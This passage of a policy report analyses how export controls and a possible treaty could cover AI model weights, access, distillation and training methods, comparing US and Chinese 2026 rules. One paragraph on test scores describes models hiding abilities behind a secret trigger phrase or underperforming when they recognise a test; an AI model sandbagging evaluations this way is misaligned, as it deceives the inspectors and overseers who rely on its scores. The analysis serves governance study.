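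The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers instead of the model itself. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs could count as technology, if they are information needed to develop or use a controlled item. For example, if a user in another country asks for a way to get malicious code past a particular security product, and the model provides one that works, the user has received what might be technology for developing intrusion software, which the Wassenaar lists control. On this theory, it makes no difference whether a model or a human consultant wrote the text.

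The theory would justify blocking certain answers, but the June order covered all of them, including help with a tax form. The letter also didn't name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop. To defend a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about. The theory also doesn't cover anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because nobody sends that person the answer.

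Treating all access as release could even defeat its own purpose, because published software is usually excluded from control. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on that exclusion. If each use of Fable 5 released the model to the user, Anthropic had released it to a very large part of the public, which closely resembles publication.

### Distillation

The best technical reason for treating access as a kind of transfer is distillation, in which a developer trains its own "student" model on the outputs of another "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them piece by piece. This adjusts the student's weights until it responds similarly to the teacher. The teacher's weights never leave their server, and the student can have a different size and architecture.

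When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also reported results for smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Its researchers also trained one of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, by trial and error without a teacher model. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
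|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Same starting model, no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student had about a twentieth of R1's parameters and came within ten points of it on all three tests. It was also cheap to train. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

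6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × (8 × 10⁵ × 5,000) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations,

less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

Much smaller sets of examples can help too. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 worked solutions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the same mathematics test rose from 8 out of 30 to 15. The model had probably learned the mathematics in its original training and learned how to apply it from the examples, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach that much mathematics. Distillation therefore works best for a developer that already has a good model.

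These results probably overstate what an outsider could get from a closed-weight model. DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, whereas companies often hide or summarise the reasoning of their closed models. Developers can also check answers to mathematics and programming problems automatically and discard the bad examples. A student model may not come as close to Mythos 5 at breaking into well-defended networks.

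Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and has called for tighter controls on China, and its figures don't show how much the companies' models improved. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a provider that looked at each account separately might notice nothing odd.

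Worries about distillation may also have contributed to the June order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

Distillation makes access to a model more valuable than the answers alone, but it is a poor substitute for a copy of the weights. A distiller needs a good model of its own and many thousands of answers, and ends up with only part of the original model's ability. This is a reason to watch for bulk querying, but a weak reason to treat each conversation as an export. Distillation also exposes a gap in the security conditions of the 2025 US rule on model weights, which allowed operators to offer access through a narrow question-and-answer interface.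 That interface protects the weights file but still lets users collect the answers they need for distillation.

### The November rule on renting chips

The United States took a different approach to remote access in November 2026, this time for chips. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, or to its foreign subsidiaries, wherever the chips were going. But these companies could rent time on the same kind of chips in a third country. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies getting around the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

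As Morrison Foerster explain, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is based there. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit works out at

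12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

At eight chips per copy, 750 chips could run about 90 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. The same chips would need more than four years, even at full speed, to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore covers rentals that are much too small for the largest training runs.

The rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one. It also applies when a data centre changes its business, so an operator in Brazil that bought its chips to serve local banks would need a licence before it rented more than the limit to a Chinese company. Operators already providing that much have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

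This design is legally more careful than the June order. The controlled item is still a chip, which an exporter ships and an inspector can find, and the service matters only as a condition on the chip's use. BIS therefore didn't have to argue that renting a computer exports it. But the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer can hide behind a shell company or spread its work across unconnected data centres.

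A limit on computing power can restrict large-scale use, but it would do little about distillation. Suppose the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens altogether. At two operations per parameter for each token, a trillion-parameter model would need 6.4 × 10²² operations to produce them. About 25 of the chips described above could do that in a month, far fewer than 750, so a distiller could stay well below the limit.

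### What a treaty would have to decide

Drafters could leave remote access out of the controls, as China's 2026 draft list does by exempting online services. This would be easy to administer, but one party could then run a listed model for another party's armed forces even if the treaty banned transferring the weights. Those forces could use the model to plan operations or search for software flaws without holding the weights themselves.

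However, a good reason to treat access more leniently than a copy is that the host can end access. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in an evening, which would have been impossible if its customers had held the weights. A host could likewise cut off a state that broke the agreement, unless the state had its own copy and the hardware to run it.

Because a host government could cut off access, countries without frontier developers might refuse to give up weights of their own unless hosts promised not to withdraw service for unrelated political reasons. The treaty's inspectors would face the same risk if they tested listed models over the internet. A host government could shut them out halfway through, as happened by accident to the UK institute in June.

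The June order also suggests that nationality is a bad test for access. A company can identify the organisation paying a large bill more easily than it can establish every user's citizenship, and a treaty mainly concerns what states and large organisations do. Drafters could define a controlled service by the customer and the amount of computing power supplied, much as the November rule does. They could exempt ordinary use and require providers to check the identity of large customers, keep records, and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data together. Inspectors could audit those records, although providers would want to protect their customers' privacy.

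The parties would also have to agree on how dangerous a service must be before they restrict it. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it has a sensitive ability and controlling it only if it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic relied on the second test in its defence in June, when it argued that other models could do the same things. That test would keep the number of controlled services small, but someone would have to compare each new model with everything else available, and the answer would change with every release. The first test is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. Its supporters can argue that waiting for proof of a new danger may mean acting too late. That argument is strongest for weights, which nobody can recall, and weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can switch the service off when evidence of harm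 appears, though this won't undo an attack or erase a student model already trained.

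## What does China's 2026 draft list say about models and methods?

On 16 October 2026, four months after the US order on Anthropic's models, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The proposal, Announcement No. 48, covers closed model weights, as the US entry of 2025 did, but also some of the methods developers use to train and run models (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the proposed technologies in advance.

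### Prohibited and restricted technologies

The catalogue has two parts. Technologies in the first may not leave China under any circumstances, while those in the second, much longer part are subject to restrictions, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The draft would add 14 technologies to the first part and 26 to the second. The additions come from AI, solar power and biomedicine.

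China has long used this catalogue to control know-how. A revision in July 2025 added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, and the new draft would restrict the engineering behind polysilicon production lines that can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The catalogue mostly doesn't control products made with the listed technologies. A training method is therefore a fairly ordinary candidate for it, whereas the US drafters created an entry that covers only weights.

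*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, describes the draft's AI entries. The draft would prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services. China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

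These two entries depend on where the training data came from, not on how capable the model is. A small model trained on core data would be prohibited, while a much stronger one trained on public web pages might need only a licence, or nothing at all. To classify a model, officials would have to examine the developer's training records and trust that they were complete, because they couldn't tell from the weights.

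The draft also restricts the core technologies of any large model that meets at least one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The core technologies are the model's weights, checkpoints, source code and architecture, along with methods for optimising training and inference (running the finished model). So a developer in Hangzhou that kept its weights in China could still need a licence to show a partner in Dubai how it made its training more efficient.

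Other entries cover AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. According to Rong, the draft would restrict planning technology that lets an agent break a task into at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the subtasks. It would also restrict technology for coordinating 60 or more agents at once. These entries come closer to measuring ability than a count of operations does, but the 90% threshold needs an agreed set of tasks, because almost any agent can reach it if the tasks are easy enough.

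The draft restricts technology for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips in a computing cluster, scheduling their communication and keeping a training run going when parts fail. A company would need a licence to sell a foreign customer the source code of the software that manages such a cluster. Frontier developers would call much of this technology part of their training recipe.

### How the three tests would behave over time

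The compute test would go out of date for the same reasons as the US threshold. The parameter test behaves differently because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a tenth of 10²⁶. This model would be on the list because of its size alone.

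Inspectors can verify a model's parameter count more easily than the number of operations used to train it. Anyone with the weight file and a description of the architecture can count the parameters, and storing each one in fewer bits doesn't change the total. The file doesn't reliably record the training operations. But developers can design around a parameter limit. A company with a 2.1-trillion-parameter model could prune 5% of the weights, leaving 1.995 trillion, probably with little loss of ability. The pruned model would be restricted only if it met one of the other tests.

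The ranking test adjusts automatically as new models are released. If a Chinese model ranks eighth in October and foreign companies release three better ones by December, it drops to eleventh, and its unchanged weights come off the list unless it meets another test. Like the moving threshold in the US entry, this keeps the test focused on frontier models without officials having to raise a number.

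A ranking also needs an independent body to run it, because companies choose benchmarks that flatter their models, and a different benchmark can change the order. If one laboratory releases five versions of the same model, they might take up half the places. The most serious gap is that unreleased models have no public ranking. Under this test, a laboratory could hold the strongest model in the world and have nothing to declare until someone evaluated it.

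A model would need to meet only one test to be controlled, so a model that fell out of the top ten would stay controlled if it was above either of the fixed thresholds. To release it, officials would have to amend the catalogue. In the Ministry of Commerce's published answers to journalists (2026), a spokesperson promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but gave no timetable.

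Chinese models had already passed the parameter threshold when the draft came out. Rong lists three with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong counts it among the global top ten. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would have little effect on the published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. The exclusion would not apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. It covers only what a company has published, so a training method that Moonshot AI kept to itself would presumably still be restricted even though Kimi K3's weights are public.

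### Which routes abroad need a licence?

According to the spokesperson, the main question is whether restricted technology leaves China. The draft does not cover use through an app, a website, subscription software or a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software query the model. For example, a Shanghai company with a closed model of 2.2 trillion parameters could sell access to a bank in Riyadh without a technology export licence if the bank sends its questions to the company's servers in China.

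If the company installs the model on the bank's own servers, it needs a licence, because the weights have left China and another organisation holds them. If it instead puts the model in a data centre it operates in Saudi Arabia, the weights still leave China, but the spokesperson described the risk in such cases as relatively controllable and said automatic licensing could apply.

The company could also publish the weights. A new open-source release would count as an export, but it would also get an automatic licence. The spokesperson said that in most such cases companies could export as soon as they had reported. Once published, the model would be in the public domain, and the bank could download it without a licence application. Automatic licensing would presumably not cover a model trained on core data, because the catalogue's prohibited part allows no exports.

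The spokesperson exempted "lightweight" deployment on a user's own device, even when a company bases the service on a restricted model. A phone that runs a model offline has to store its weights, so this exemption lets some derivative models leave China on millions of phones. They would be small, compressed versions, and phones can't hold anything near 2 trillion parameters. But the spokesperson gave no size limit, and the line between a phone and a powerful workstation isn't clear.

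Automatic licensing for open releases resembles the notice that US encryption authors had to send from 2000 onwards, but it gives officials somewhat more power because releases still require a licence. If they later decided that a model was too dangerous to release, they could stop issuing these licences without creating a new control.

### Registration before export

The registration requirement took effect with the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October.

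It is unclear how this applies to a new open-weight release. A developer who posts weights under an open licence permits people abroad to use them, which sounds like the second case. But the ministry's wording suggests an ordinary deal with a known recipient, and the form has fields for the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export.

Officials could use these details to work out which companies were sending technology to which countries. It would be harder to trace a particular model, because the main items the announcement lists don't include a hash of the weight file, a count of training operations or the number of copies. The ministry also leaves exporters to judge for themselves whether they need to register, according to the fuller version of the spokesperson's answers carried by CCTV News (2026). If a company wrongly concludes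 that it doesn't need to register, or pretends to, officials will have no entry to question.

The announcement does not provide for publishing the register, so outsiders have no official way to see which developers have used it. This is a reasonable way for a national ministry to protect trade secrets. But a treaty partner would need at least some access, because a declaration that only the declaring government can read assures no one else.

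### The US and Chinese lists compared

| | US entry of 2025 | Chinese draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Weights | Weights, checkpoints, source code and architecture |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, rising with the best open-weight model | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank; separate entries for sensitive training data |
| Know-how | Not covered | Methods for optimising training and inference |
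| Publication | Published weights excluded | Published technology excluded; new releases get an automatic licence |
| Access over the internet | Not covered | Not covered |

The Chinese draft lists more than the US entry did, but the US entry was stricter about who could receive the items it covered. The US rule presumed denial for exports to companies based in most of the world. Chinese officials have promised easier treatment for several kinds of export and extra support for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither list covers online access, but the June order on Anthropic's models showed that US officials were willing to restrict it by other means.

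### What does Beijing want from the list?

The ministry's first stated reason is safety. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The spokesperson warned that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, and that the tools could endanger national security if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained them. The ministry also wants to encourage open-source development. It describes the revision as routine and says it targets no particular country.

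Chinese commentators have been more open about competition. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, Beijing trade professor Cui Fan says updating the catalogue would stop China's advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. Rong connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but in April 2026 Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Rong also sees the list as a bargaining chip for negotiations on AI governance.

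Outside observers had been debating the motives since July, when news came out that officials were consulting AI companies. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, emphasised Beijing's worry about the hacking abilities of Chinese models and compared the plan to the US order of June. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* relayed an account from two people involved in the talks, who said regulators wanted to prevent Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and best start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described the options at that stage as ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

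The published draft fits the worry about acquisitions better. The registration rules apply to sales of ownership, licensing deals and foreign takeovers, the ways a start-up like Manus would leave China. Officials who mainly feared that foreigners would use Chinese models for hacking would hardly have exempted online access and promised automatic licences for open releases. The ban on malicious-code technology and the restriction on using AI to find software vulnerabilities do look like safety measures. But these are separate entries, and the large-model tests would cover even a harmless translation model if it were big enough.

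### Could the two lists become one?

Officials in Washington and Beijing independently treated closed weights as something a government can list, chose 10²⁶ operations as a threshold and excluded published models. Negotiators could therefore start from closed weights that meet the compute threshold, use the parameter count as a quick check on suspicious files, and leave training methods for later. They would still need common rules for counting operations. The US entry, for example, added up all stages of training, so a country that counted only the first long run could report a lower figure for the same model.

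However, both lists regulate only exports, so even perfect enforcement would not limit the models each country trains or show the other how many it has. Each government could also grant itself exceptions. A list designed to keep technology from a rival can even make an agreement harder to reach, because the rival has good reason to see the list as part of the competition. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw a planned AI dialogue between the two governments in the same way, arguing in July that they were extending their rivalry into the rules for the technology.

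The overlap also lasted only about a month, when China's registration scheme was running and the US entry was still in the regulations, though unenforced. On 19 November, four days after the Chinese comment period ended, the United States deleted its entry in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia and that Chinese developers are moving their training to domestic chips and data centres. This move could make a future declaration harder to check. In Indonesia, a data centre's local operator and the local government might confirm how much computing power a Chinese customer used, but foreign inspectors would need Beijing's permission to check this in Inner Mongolia.

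## How could a treaty define which weight files it covers?

A treaty might control a capability tier, such as models that could help a beginner make a pathogen or break into well-defended networks. Officials would then need a rule for deciding which weight files belong to the tier. The US and Chinese lists used training compute, parameter count and rank, and a treaty could also use scores on agreed tests. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that accurate conditions for relaxing an AI agreement are generally harder to verify. Criteria for listing a file involve the same trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification.

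### Training compute

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, EU guidelines ask developers to estimate training compute before a run begins and to notify the EU's AI Office if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Developers can either track the use of their chips or calculate the operations from the model's architecture. The six operations per parameter and token in earlier examples consist of two on the way forward through the network and four on the way back, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its 2025 entry on model weights. A model with N parameters and D tokens of data therefore takes 6ND operations. With a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is

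6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The two methods can give different totals, for example when a cluster repeats work after a crash. The EU lets developers choose between them, but a treaty would have to prescribe one and say how to count low-precision arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under the draft, a run's total is the number of operations performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower it by switching to 4-bit arithmetic.

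The total compute used in training is hard for outsiders to check because the developer keeps the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm a reported figure. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors supervised access to the code and data before any run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

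Developers can also stay under a threshold honestly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe several ways to do this, such as reusing an existing model, enlarging a smaller one, or using more computing power when the model runs, which lets it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of run-time compute can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then match one trained with 10²⁶ on some problems. The estimate is rough because researchers designed the underlying experiments for other purposes.

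*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. This could describe an online service quite well, but it can't classify a file, because whoever holds the file decides how much compute to use when running it. States would also struggle to control that use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting how people run models. Fifteen already have some commercial basis, but Ansari judged none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

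A fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited an estimate of two publicly available models above 10²⁶ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

The parties could lower the threshold as methods improve, but smaller training runs are easier to hide. At the chip speed used earlier, a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations takes nearly 13,000 chips, and one of 10²⁴ takes about 130. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 advanced chips but might miss smaller ones.

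### Parameter count

The developer chooses the number of parameters before training, and inspectors can count them from the file afterwards, as with China's parameter test. But the developer can get below a parameter limit by pruning the model or by training a smaller one on more data. Training takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so halving the parameters lets the developer double the data for the same compute.

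A parameter threshold also goes out of date as small models improve. Inspectors who find an undeclared file with two trillion parameters have good reason to ask about it, but a file with 200 billion parameters isn't necessarily harmless.

### Measured performance

Test scores come closest to measuring the capabilities the parties care about. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by capability, but they note that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is a smaller problem for a list of files than for a ban on training, because there is no file to list until training has begun. The parties could treat every model above a modest compute threshold as listed until a testing body had examined it.

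An early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 used a definition of this kind, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Under that standard, a developer could not have avoided coverage by using better methods to reach the same performance with less compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final bill, which the governor vetoed, went back to a plain compute threshold combined with a training cost above $100 million.

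Scores also depend on how much the tester spends. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a working exploit on each independent attempt, and a program can check automatically whether the exploit works. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The same file would fail a 50% threshold with one attempt and pass it with 100. A treaty would need to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools the model can use, although an attacker might spend more than the testers did.

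Companies usually want their models to score high on capability tests, but under a treaty some would want low scores. A developer could train a model to fail on sensitive questions unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. A model might also recognise a test and do worse on it without its developer having planned this. Testers who can only prompt the model could easily miss the hidden ability. Testers with the weights could fine-tune the model on some correct solutions, which often brings the ability out, but the developer would have to trust them with the file. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model belongs on the list, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

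### Rank relative to other models

A treaty could set its threshold relative to the largest training run to date, which would keep the number of listed models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. However, a developer cannot know its model's rank without reliable information about everyone else's models. A country could also distort the list by keeping its largest run secret, because the threshold would then be too low and would cover other countries' weaker models.

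Defining coverage by rank has a more basic flaw for a treaty about dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after ten better models appear. Dropping it from the list makes sense only if anyone could already get something better, which is why the 2025 US entry compared closed models only with published ones. Its operative text also based the comparison on the most efficient published training methods and stopped the resulting threshold from falling as algorithms improved, so a model exempt one year would not have needed a licence the next.

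### Copies, descendants and parts

Anyone who holds a listed file can produce a different one from it, often within hours. Existing rules on modified models mostly deal with a different problem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁵. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Further training by the original developer never counts as creating a new model.

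Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower figure for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold. They treat a 2% fall in a model's prediction error as the smallest change that observers can reliably detect. If error falls with the 0.15 power of compute, a developer needs

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute to achieve it, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

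These figures help separate a substantially new model from a light adaptation. A treaty on listed weights needs to cover both, since a lightly modified copy is nearly as capable as the original. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that thresholds based on the amount of fine-tuning miss changes that take little computation, such as removing a model's safeguards, and that developers can stay just below them. The California bill avoided this gap with a "covered model derivative" category, which included unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and copies combined with other software. A copy fine-tuned with more than that, at a cost above $10 million, became a covered model in its own right.

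Quantising a model (storing its weights at lower precision) involves little or no training, and merging two models can be as simple as averaging their weights. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, makes two fine-tuned versions with 10²⁵ operations each, and merges them. Adding the totals for the two versions gives 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold, but this counts the base model's training twice. The US entry's technical notes say that no training operation should count more than once, so the correct total would be 7 × 10²⁵.

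Those notes also cover distillation, which the rule's preamble left unclear. If more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must also count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights are unpublished too, the developer must count the operations that trained it. A developer that splits the data generation among several such models must count the training of the largest one.

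An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software combines with a base model when it runs. For a grid of 16,000 by 16,000 weights, a typical adapter might consist of two strips of 16,000 by 16. That is 512,000 numbers instead of 256 million, or 0.2%. At the same ratio, an adapter for a trillion-parameter model has 2 billion parameters, far below any likely threshold. But a recipient who already has the base model needs only the adapter. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by listing the ingredients used in the last step of making a nerve agent.

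A developer could also cut a trillion-parameter file into 100 parts of 10 billion parameters each. Or it could combine the file with random numbers to make two files that each look random and are useless until combined. Encryption has a similar effect, and the key is short enough to send in a text message. An entry should therefore treat parts and encrypted copies the same way as the whole file.

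### An illustrative example: one model and five variants

The model, scores and ranks in this example are invented. The model has a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, scores 80% on the agreed tests and ranks eighth in the world. It meets all four of the alternative criteria for listing: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 900 billion parameters, a score of at least 70%, or a place in the top ten. Its developer then makes five variants of it. The table shows whether each variant stays listed, with compute counted in two ways and each variant ranked against other developers' models.

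| Variant | Compute, new training only | Compute, all ancestors included | Parameters | Test score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for hacking | No (10²⁴) | Yes (1.21 × 10²⁶) | Yes (1 trillion) | Yes (82%) | Yes (7th) |
| Quantised to 4 bits | No (none) | Yes (1.2 × 10²⁶) | Yes (1 trillion) | Yes (77%) | Yes (10th) |
| Pruned by 20% and briefly retrained | No (10²⁴) | Yes (1.21 × 10²⁶) | No (800 billion) | Yes (73%) | No (14th) |
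| Original merged with the fine-tuned variant | No (none) | Yes (1.21 × 10²⁶) | Yes (1 trillion) | Yes (81%) | Yes (8th) |
| Distilled into a smaller model | No (3 × 10²⁴) | Yes (1.25 × 10²⁶) | No (100 billion) | No (66%) | No (30th) |

Training the distilled model on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The original model generated a fifth of those tokens, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the US rule, the developer adds both figures to the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the original.

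Training compute gives either the weakest or the strongest coverage, depending on whether officials count the compute used to train a model's ancestors. If they do, all five variants stay listed, but the count then depends on where each model came from, which an inspector can't determine from the file. The score criterion fails to cover only the distilled model, which might still pass 70% if the testers allowed it more attempts. The parameter and rank criteria both fail to cover the pruned model, although it remains above the agreed score.

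### Ancestry or purpose?

A "derived from" clause would explicitly cover models made from a listed model. Officials would not need to measure a fine-tuned copy again, and its developer could not avoid the listing by adjusting the copy's size or score. However, it would be hard to decide how much of a listed model another model must retain to count as derived from it. The Chemical Weapons Convention generally exempts mixtures from declaration if they contain only a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. Models have no equivalent of concentration, since a merged model that takes a tenth of its weights' values from a listed model may keep very little of that model's ability or a good deal of it.

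Without a limit, the clause would cover a spam filter that someone trained on the outputs of a listed model. It might eventually cover almost every new language model, since developers train on web pages and many now contain AI-written text. The US exclusion for published data avoids this. A treaty could also let a testing body exempt descendants that fall well below the tier. Inspectors would also need to prove that a model descends from a listed one. They may be able to match a lightly modified copy to its original, but a distilled model has entirely different weights, so they would depend mainly on training records.

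A purpose clause would instead cover any weights that someone makes or holds for a prohibited use, whatever their size or ancestry. It would apply to techniques the drafters had not imagined, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applies to unlisted poisons. However, inspectors can't determine purpose from a weight file, so they would need evidence such as emails, budgets or witnesses. The clause would also give honest developers little help in working out what to declare. It would fit better in the treaty's general ban, while the control list defined weights by ancestry. The list could still include a narrow purpose test to cover changes that someone makes specifically to avoid it.

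### A specimen entry

A short entry for closed-weight models might combine these elements as follows:

> **Advanced model weights**
>
> 1. The weights of any AI model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train, counting all stages, or that reaches the agreed score on the parties' tests.
> 2. Any weights derived from these by further training, changes in precision, pruning or merging, or by training in which more than 10% of operations use a listed model's unpublished outputs.
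> 3. Any adapter, part or encrypted copy from which a holder, alone or with others, could assemble weights covered by paragraph 1 or 2.
> 4. Any weights that a developer has altered or divided in order to avoid this entry.
>
> *The testing body may release weights covered by paragraph 2 if they stay below the agreed score after it has fine-tuned them and run them with the agreed computing budget.*

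This wording leaves loopholes. A developer could post a listed model's outputs on an obscure website, call them published and then train on them. The drafters could close this gap by excluding from the exemption for published data anything the developer published itself or paid someone else to publish. A developer that kept a listed model's outputs to 9% of its training would also escape paragraph 2, though the student model might still reach the agreed score.

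The score matters only if somebody runs the tests. An efficient developer could train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and never submit it for testing. The parties could require tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 publicly released models above that level by the end of 2028, and there would be unreleased ones too. There could be far more requests to release descendants. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, one website hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models at the end of 2024. Closed models have fewer descendants because fewer people hold the weights, but even a few hundred requests a year would be a lot of work for a body that had to fine-tune each model before testing it.

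## Can training methods and algorithmic insights be listed at all?

The specimen entry covers only weights. A laboratory could tell a foreign partner everything it knew about training a listed model and still comply. How much this matters depends on how much of what models can do comes from better methods rather than more computing power.

### How quickly do better methods erode a threshold?

The eight-month halving time used earlier comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated it from more than 200 evaluations of language models on two standard collections of text. The 95% confidence interval is around 5 to 14 months.

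If the halving time is h months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take, t months from now,

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h) operations.

The table shows how much the answer varies across the confidence interval.

| Halving time | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
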